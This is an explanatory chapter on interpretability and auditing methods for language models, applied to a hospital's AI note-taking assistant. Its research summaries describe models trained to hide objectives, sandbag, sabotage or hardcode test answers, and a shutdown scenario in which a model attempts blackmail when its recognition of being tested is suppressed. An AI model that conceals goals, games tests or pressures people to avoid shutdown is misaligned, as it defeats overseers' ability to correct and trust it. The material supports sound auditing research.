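Researchers need probes because they can't read a network one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit that produces one of the numbers in a layer, and most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things rather than to a single concept such as fever or tremor. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading explanation, superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons.

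The smallest example has three features and two neurons. The network gives each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

- fever: (1, 0)
- rash: (−0.5, 0.87)
- tremor: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the first neuron's activity, and the second is the second neuron's. The overlap of two directions is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. For fever and rash it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other two pairs also give −0.5. When the first neuron's activity is −0.5, the patient may have a rash or a tremor, so that neuron does not represent any one symptom.

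Together, the two neurons can identify a symptom that occurs alone. When only fever is present, the activity is (1, 0), which has an overlap of 1 with fever and −0.5 with each of the other symptoms. Ignoring negative overlaps leaves only fever. With fever and rash together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right symptoms at half strength. With all three symptoms, the activity is (0, 0), the same as for a healthy patient. A network can therefore safely represent more features than it has neurons only if those features seldom occur together. Most concepts meet this condition, since few texts discuss, for example, tremors, tax law and Portuguese grammar together.

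### Sparse autoencoders

In the example the directions are known, but in a real network researchers have to find them. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, by rewriting a layer's activity as a few active features at a time and then rebuilding the activity from them. The encoder turns the activity *x* into feature strengths *f*, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

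f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

in which the first part measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the activity. The second part is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once and nobody would be able to read the result.

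An autoencoder that had found the three symptom directions would reconstruct the activity for a rash alone exactly. The encoder would output 0, 1 and 0, and the decoder would return (−0.5, 0.87). For fever and rash together, the encoder would output 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder would rebuild only half of the activity. The penalty adds a further error. With one symptom present, the best strength *t* is 1 − λ/2, the value that minimises (1 − *t*)² + λ*t*. If λ is 0.2, the trained autoencoder outputs a strength of 0.9 for a symptom that is fully present.

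After training, researchers name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They check the name by making the feature stronger or weaker and observing the model's output. The main advantage over probes is that nobody has to decide beforehand what the features will be. A model company could run the assistant's diagnosis requests through an autoencoder and look for features that are never active during note-taking, without knowing what it would find.

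### Tracing a single answer

A list of active features doesn't show how they lead to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to explain this. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. The transcoder learns to predict the output of one of the network's calculation steps from that step's input, so it can replace the step.

1. Train a transcoder, with up to 30 million features, to imitate the steps that process each word's numbers.
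2. Put it in place of those steps. The result is a replacement model built from features that people can try to name.
3. For one prompt, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" with no interpretation. Copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. The replacement now gives exactly the original's output for this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each feature to the later features it influences. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activity times the weight of the connection, so an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6. The finished drawing is an attribution graph.
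5. Remove the unimportant parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.
6. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the resulting graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

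A medical example is closer to the hospital's problem. The researchers gave the model a description of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and had it name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not name the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model chose a symptom of a different illness. In this case, at least, the model reached a diagnosis internally and used it, which no one could have established from its answer alone.

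Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Many failures come from the copied attention patterns. For example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but the graph didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

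Other failures come from the error nodes. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the unusual prompt. This seriously limits the study of unplanned uses, because the transcoder works worst on text unlike its training data. If the speech recogniser badly garbled a consultation, the model's response might be just as hard to trace.

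Rudin's objection to explanations applies here too. In one test, before the corrections in step 3, the replacement for a small model predicted the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts. Even a replacement that always gave the same output might calculate it differently. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, their method predicted the effects a few layers later reasonably well, but its predictions were much worse for effects many layers later. The interventions in step 6 are therefore the strongest evidence, and a graph without them is only a hypothesis.

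A company can use the method on another company's model if the model's weights are public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for several such models. The assistant's provider built its output filter on a small open language model, so if the tools support that model, the provider could trace why the filter let a list of diagnoses through.

### Could anyone understand every component?

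If people could name every feature in a model and work out how the features interact, they could in principle predict its behaviour in untested uses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. At one minute per feature, one person would need roughly 280 working years of 2,000 hours to read them all. About 65 per cent of the features were never active in a large sample of text, and skipping those would cut the total to about 100 years. A large company could afford that, but it would have to repeat the work for each new model.

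A greater difficulty is that the list would be incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured how much of OpenAI's GPT-4 an autoencoder with 16 million features failed to capture. When they replaced part of GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Someone who read all 16 million features would therefore still miss much of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model.

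The features also depend on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for one feature that was active in all twelve. They found none because the transcoder had split the concept into narrower ones, and larger transcoders tended to split concepts further. A broad feature can also fail to activate on cases that have their own narrower features. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on New York or Los Angeles. This could mislead an auditor who watched a feature labelled "request for a diagnosis". If the dictionary also contained a feature for skin complaints, the broad feature might not activate when a clinician asked about a rash.

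Researchers usually respond by having a language model write the labels. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested this. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, and wrote a short label for that neuron. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict the neuron's activity on other texts, and the researchers scored the label by how well the predictions matched the real activity. They labelled all 307,200 neurons, but only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect. Superposition makes neurons especially hard to label, and autoencoder features are generally easier.

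Automating the labelling removes most of the human labour but not the mistakes. If 1 per cent of 34 million labels were wrong, that would be 340,000 labels, and nobody would know which. Ameisen and colleagues found such mistakes in their own work on addition. They had labelled one feature as standing for sums that end in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could discover this because they could run every small addition and see when each feature was active, but nobody can run every sentence about chest pain. A label summarises only the texts that somebody happened to look at, so it may not hold for the different texts that come with an unplanned use.

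*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey by researchers from many organisations, describes reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. It regards none of these steps as solved. Current dictionaries take a lot of computation and leave errors. They also rely on the assumption that a network stores concepts as directions, which may be only partly true. Understanding every component of a large language model is therefore still a research goal, and no hospital should accept a provider's claim to have done it.

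### The negative results for sparse autoencoders

An incomplete dictionary could still be worth having if it helped with practical tasks. Scaling autoencoders to larger models was once one of the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported testing whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts that had not appeared in training. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes on the model's raw activity, which also needed little compute. The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders lower priority, at least for the time being.

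Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, came to a similar conclusion from a wider set of tests. They compared the two kinds of classifier in conditions where autoencoders might help, such as when there are few examples or some of the labels are wrong. Averaged over their datasets, simple logistic regression on the raw activity performed better in every condition. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until compared with a stronger method. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better, which makes the result more credible.

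It is not very surprising that autoencoders do worse on this task. The encoder calculates the features from the raw activity, so they can't contain information that the activity lacks, and the reconstruction error shows that some is lost. A classifier based on the features can outperform one based on the raw activity only if the dictionary happens to contain the right concept in a form that is easier to learn.

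Defenders of autoencoders reply that this was the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) put the argument in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Harmful intent is a known concept, and anyone with labelled examples of it can train a probe. An unplanned use has no labelled examples because nobody has thought of it yet. The hospital's provider should use a probe to block requests for diagnoses, but an autoencoder remains a reasonable choice for learning what else clinicians' requests activate in the model.

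The reply is fair, but the evidence for discovery is also mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to look for misleading patterns and poor-quality data, which comes close to discovery. They got similar results with simpler methods, though their results don't rule out other uses of autoencoders. Auditing games, in which investigators search for a behaviour that someone planted in a model, test discovery more directly.

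### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that needs no dictionary, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens turns the activity at one point in the network into a ranked list of words. It starts from a gradient, as input attribution does, but averages it over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

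Here *h* is the activity in a middle layer at one word, and *h′* is the activity in the final layer at that word or a later one. *J* is a table of numbers that converts a change in *h* into its typical effect on *h′*, averaged over prompts to remove effects peculiar to any one of them. The researchers multiply *h* by *J* and then apply the model's own last step, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that this activity usually makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Once the researchers have computed *J* for a layer, each reading takes a single multiplication.

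In one experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The output contained only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and when the researchers swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

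The lens covers only a part of the activity that Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, which they found accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer. The J-space is still influential. They split each concept's direction into a component inside the J-space, typically 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and a component outside it. Exchanging only the inside component succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside component.

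They also removed the strongest J-space directions. The model could still judge the mood of a text, extract an answer from a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions, but its summaries, translations and multi-step reasoning became much worse than those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The assistant's notes are summaries, so the lens would probably pick up some of the processing behind them, but it could miss whatever the model does routinely.

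One experiment bears on whether language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company, where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model said it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. The model still refused in the great majority of runs, and the scenario differs greatly from a clinic. But the result suggests that a model can behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested.

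The lens names only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so a longer medical term may appear in pieces or not at all. It lists words without showing how they relate, so a reader who saw "clot" and "exclude" couldn't tell whether the model had ruled out a clot or was proposing to test for one. Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some later ones. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for human review, but they don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch every harmful plan.

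Other recent methods produce whole sentences. In a natural-language autoencoder, one part describes the activity in words and another rebuilds the activity from the description, so training rewards descriptions that keep the important information. These methods can express relations that the Jacobian lens can't, but they take much more compute to run and can produce fluent descriptions of things that are not in the activity.

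For the patient with the swollen calf, the model company could apply the lens to the transcript just before the consultant's remark. If "clot" already ranked high after the patient's description, the model had probably connected the symptom with a clot without the consultant's help. If "clot" didn't appear, the result would be ambiguous, because the idea might be represented in the large part of the model's activity that the lens doesn't cover. The testers would still need to delete the remark and run the transcript again.

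## Whether inspection helps auditors find hidden behaviour

Methods for looking inside a model are worth an auditor's time only if they reveal problems the auditor would otherwise miss. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because when an audit finds nothing, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore plant a hidden behaviour in a model, one that ordinary use and direct questions don't reveal, and see whether auditors can find it.

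### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and often also trains the model not to admit to it. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it with limited time and a fixed set of tools, which may be only a chat window or may include the model's weights and training data. They win if their final description matches the behaviour.

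Suppose the note-taker's provider made a copy of the assistant that recommends one brand of painkiller in letters about patients over 60. An auditor who reported only that the assistant sometimes mentions brand names would probably lose, because they would have noticed an effect of the rule without finding the rule itself.

The benefit of a tool is the auditors' success rate with it minus their success rate without it. Small experiments measure this difference imprecisely. If auditors win 6 of 16 games without a tool and 10 of 16 with it, the tool seems to add 25 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to 59.

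It is difficult to run enough auditing games with people. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that human auditors can't replay a game once they know the answer, and that they differ in skill. Researchers have therefore turned to language-model agents, which can start the same game afresh as often as needed. The results show how much a tool helps an agent, but it might help a person more or less.

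### Games with human auditors

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective called reward-model sycophancy and to conceal it. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. The objective was to get high scores from this program, even where people would not like the result. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a game with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate into every recipe and to ask for tips. Auditors may notice such oddities quickly without seeing that they have a common cause.

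Three of the four teams in the 2025 game identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Their tools included sparse autoencoders. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent. The game showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams were too few to measure what any one tool contributed.

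Anthropic later had an agent play the same game. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. This is good evidence for inspection, though Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent and warns that the results may be unrepresentative.

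*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a single team of auditors examine ten models, which is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. Sparse autoencoders and probes showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when knowing which models were sandbagging made suspicious patterns much easier to find.

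Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also tested for false alarms. They gave a human auditor and an automated agent three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. Together, the auditor and the agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid the evidence in individual ones. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did, so this was an easy case.

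### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues wanted enough games to compare tools properly, so they chose 14 behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and agreeing with users who are wrong. They planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

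The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most games it also had one extra tool. After investigating, it made ten guesses and won if any of them was right. With 13 sets of tools and 16 attempts at each model, it ran 11,648 audits.

The most successful tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. In text completion, the audited model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer.

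| What the agent had | Audits won |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (white-box) | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools had mixed effects. This table gives their average effect on the success rate, compared with chat alone.

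| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against admitting it | Stronger training against admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Less than 1 point | −3.8 points |

Honesty steering lowers these averages. It pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers, but it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads. On the easiest group of models, it lowered performance by 11 points, so the other four white-box tools must have added about 11 points on average. It probably also caused most of the loss on the harder groups. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole, and that no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

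Inspection helped in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, whose active features pointed to regulation. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to 14 successes, but two of the helper-written black-box tools led to 15.

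In AuditBench, a model's internal activity sometimes contained useful evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. The gap also appeared with black-box tools. Agents that had text completion without the helper never used text completion in two thirds of their attempts.

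The result is still useful to someone choosing tools today, because an auditor has to draw conclusions from the evidence as well as collect it. However, all 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### The effect of how a behaviour was planted

The AuditBench groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3 per cent in the easiest group to 22.2 per cent in the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues had not made the behaviours equally strong in every group, and a model that misbehaves more often is easier to catch.

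Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, removed most of that difference. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then applied four white-box tools. Success still varied widely. With activation oracles, for example, an investigator identified the quirk 41 per cent of the time in one set of models and 16 per cent in another set matched for strength. No training method made quirks consistently easy to find, since the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model.

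Szablewski and colleagues also retrained models for one quirk with the examples in a different order, and the scores changed little, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the differences. They conclude that a tool's score on one specially trained model is weak evidence of how well the tool works in general. The method that most resembled ordinary training often produced the quirks that were hardest to find, which suggests that auditing real products may be harder. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and the tools might work differently on larger ones.

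Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted behaviours much closer to the hospital's concerns. Their models favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 such models after seeing ten answers affected by the bias, an advantage the hospital wouldn't have. It found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens all helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent's reports on the age bias worse.

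The more often a model mentioned the bias when asked to reason step by step, the better the agent performed without white-box tools, with a correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with 720 models that made decisions by hidden rules. When the models explained their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based input attribution improved predictions of their decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, and a related method did better still. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The case for inspection is therefore strongest when a model's own explanation is missing or wrong, but the auditor may not know when that is.

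### Behaviour that nobody planted

The hospital is more likely to face an accidental fault than a planted one. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary models. They cite Szablewski and colleagues as a warning that results on planted behaviours can vary with the training method, and they think it is unclear whether such results carry over to natural behaviour.

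In counterfactual experiments, an agent changes one part of a prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a short program containing a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min", and returns a random whole number. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The agent could therefore tell that the names had caused the mistake without looking at Gemma's internal activity.

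The researchers used thousands of such investigations to build a test for explanations. They showed another agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. They counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

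None of the three tools improved the predictions. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the one in AuditBench, and the result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google. This makes it less likely that a weak auditor explains the tools' poor results, although predicting the effect of a change is a different task from finding an unknown behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference from auditing games. A planted quirk often appears in a model's activity as something absent from the conversation, such as a secret word, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. For the randomly generated number, a tool might show that Gemma was representing "minimum" and "range", but the agent could already see those words and needed to know whether one had led to the other. Among the changes that affected behaviour, the natural-language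 autoencoder's output explicitly linked a cause to its effect in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of an odd behaviour. Claude Opus could guess the cause in each case from a description of the behaviour alone. This may weaken the defence that these tools are for suggesting explanations, not for choosing between them. However, four cases are too few to settle whether the tools help suggest explanations, and an explanation is easier to guess once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

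Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is limited because anyone who can change the prompt doesn't need a tool to predict what the change will do. Inspection would be most valuable where no change to the prompt can give a clear answer, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had silently recognised a test. The researchers also excluded tools that alter a model's activity and didn't test circuit tracing. Their result is a reason to distrust readings of internal activity that nobody can check, but it doesn't show that such readings are always wrong.

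### Auditing the hospital's assistant

An auditor of the note-taker should start by searching the training data. This was one of the most important methods in Anthropic's auditing game, and it doesn't require knowing how the model works. The provider has the 12,000 notes it used for fine-tuning, and a search might show, for example, that notes about older patients rarely record a referral.

Next, the auditor should have a language model write several hundred varied consultations and requests, run them through the finished assistant, and read the most worrying results in full. The techniques that did best in AuditBench need more direct access to the assistant's underlying language model than its text box gives. The auditor can ask the provider to run those techniques if the model company allows it.

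Counterfactual experiments are the best way to follow up a suspicion. The auditor changes only the patient's sex, age or ethnicity in a transcript and compares the assistant's lists of diagnoses. The auditor can also delete the consultant's remark about a blood clot and make the same comparison. Thirty answers to each version are enough to reveal an effect as large as the one in Gemma. The auditor would need nearly 400 answers to each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

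White-box tools come last, except for the output filter. The provider built the filter on a small open model, so an auditor can compare the filter with that model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with an earlier version of it. For the rented language model, the hospital can only ask the model company what it looked for and how. Some companies use white-box tools before a release. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports using natural-language autoencoders in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

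A reading from any of these tools is a reason to run an experiment. Suppose a feature labelled "elderly patient" is active whenever the assistant produces a short list of diagnoses. If changing the age in the transcript lengthens the list, the hospital has found a fault, whether or not the label was right. That result justifies stopping the affected use, reporting the fault to the provider and testing the repair on new transcripts, but it doesn't show why the fault arose or whether there are others. If changing the age makes no difference, the auditor has no evidence of harm from the feature and should not report it as a bias.

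When an audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault falls, but by how much depends on the detection rate. If *π* is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the chance that the audit would find it, and the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains is

π(1 − d) / ( π(1 − d) + 1 − π )

Suppose *π*, the chance of a fault before the audit, is 20 per cent. With the 58 per cent detection rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean audit lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. With the 22 per cent average for the hardest group, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent. Nobody knows which rate, if either, applies to the hospital's assistant.

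Repeating an audit may not help much, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. An audit that always finds one half of all faults and never the other has a detection rate of 50 per cent, whether it is run once or ten times. Treating the ten runs as independent would wrongly give a rate of 99.9 per cent.

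Some methods also find only behaviours the auditor already suspects. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) introduces a way to bring out a hidden behaviour by briefly training the model on similar examples. The method needs a separate set of examples for each suspected behaviour, and its rates of missed faults and false alarms are unknown.

The hospital can at least test its auditor. The provider could prepare five copies of the assistant and add a line to the system prompts of two, telling them to leave out any allergy that a relative mentions. If the auditor misses both altered copies, a report that finds no fault in the real assistant is very weak evidence that it has none. If the auditor finds both and flags none of the others, the hospital can put more trust in such a report for faults of that kind, though a fault that arose in training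 could be much harder to find than one in a prompt.

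## Watching how a system is used and responding to change

An audit covers only the version of the assistant that the auditor examined and the uses the auditor thought to try. Clinicians keep finding new uses and the provider keeps changing components, so the hospital has to track what people ask the assistant to do and decide how to respond when that changes.

### Recording and sorting requests

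The hospital first needs a log that records each request with its time, department and output, and the versions of the model, prompt and filter. The log contains patients' symptoms and can reveal which clinician asked what. In the EU, data protection law requires a legal basis for keeping such records, gives health data extra protection and forbids collecting more data than necessary for the purpose. Before logging starts, the hospital should tell clinicians and patients about the log and decide who may read it, when to delete it and whether managers may use it to discipline staff. Replacing clinicians' names with codes lets reviewers see that one person made forty requests without learning who it was.

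A language model can then sort the requests into the tasks in the purpose statement, the excluded uses and "other". Its mistakes matter most for rare categories. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of diagnosis requests but also labels 1 per cent of all other requests as diagnoses. If the true share of diagnosis requests is 1 per cent, it reports 1.9 per cent, and if the true share is 8 per cent, it reports 8.1 per cent. An eightfold rise would look like a fourfold one. Staff can check a sample by hand to estimate both error rates, and then correct the figure:

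true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

Here *s* is the share of diagnosis requests that the model labels correctly, and *f* is the share of other requests that it mislabels as diagnosis requests.

Reviewers also need to read some cases in full. If 1 per cent of requests are for diagnoses, a random sample of 150 will contain only one or two, so it is better to draw 50 notes, 50 letters and 50 diagnoses. Reviewers can compare the notes and letters with the recordings, and the diagnoses with what the patients turned out to have. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, similarly suggests comparing predictions with outcomes for AI that supports clinical decisions. It also suggests having staff report errors, including misuse.

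Staff reports matter because a log can't show what happens after the clinician reads the output. Delegates at the MHRA's workshop likened clinicians to smoke detectors. A clinician may notice that a colleague has stopped examining patients before asking for a list, and is more likely to report this if the hospital doesn't punish the colleague.

### Clio: grouping conversations without reading them

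Sorting requests into categories written in advance can miss a use nobody expected. Anthropic built Clio to find such uses in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's five steps.

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. The program also records attributes such as the number of messages.
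2. The program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called k-means then sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It starts with *k* central points, assigns each summary to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
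4. The program arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by an attribute such as language.

Clio also protects privacy by discarding groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and by using a language model to remove any group whose description still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups that remained. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Artificial conversations may be tidier than real ones, so this figure could overstate Clio's accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

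Clio's privacy protections come with no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract private information from the program's output. A hospital using a similar program should treat the group descriptions as confidential, especially for small departments where colleagues could guess who a patient was.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, so a reviewer reading conversations one at a time would have missed the abuse. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen misuse after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 American elections. When Anthropic checked its safety classifiers, it found that they wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but often missed translations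 of sexually explicit text. Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the kinds of work people do with Claude.

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The hospital would also have to decide whether to relax its privacy protections. Suppose it analyses 1,000 requests and discards groups of fewer than 50. If 1 per cent of the requests are for diagnoses, that group has 10 members and is discarded. At 8 per cent it has 80 members and is kept, but by then the practice is well established. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

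### An eightfold rise in diagnosis requests

Suppose the hospital compares the requests from the assistant's first month with those from a month a year later. A common measure of such a change is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new/old)

| Request | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 95% | 85% | 0.011 |
| Letters | 4% | 7% | 0.017 |
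| Diagnoses | 1% | 8% | 0.146 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate shift, and anything higher is a large one. The hospital would record a moderate shift even though diagnosis requests had risen eightfold.

The index does not measure risk. If diagnosis requests had risen from 1 to 3 per cent of all requests, replacing requests for notes, the index would be only 0.02. If a fifth of all requests had moved from notes to letters, which the purpose statement allows, it would be 0.41. The move to letters would trigger an automatic alert set at 0.25, but the rise in diagnosis requests would not.

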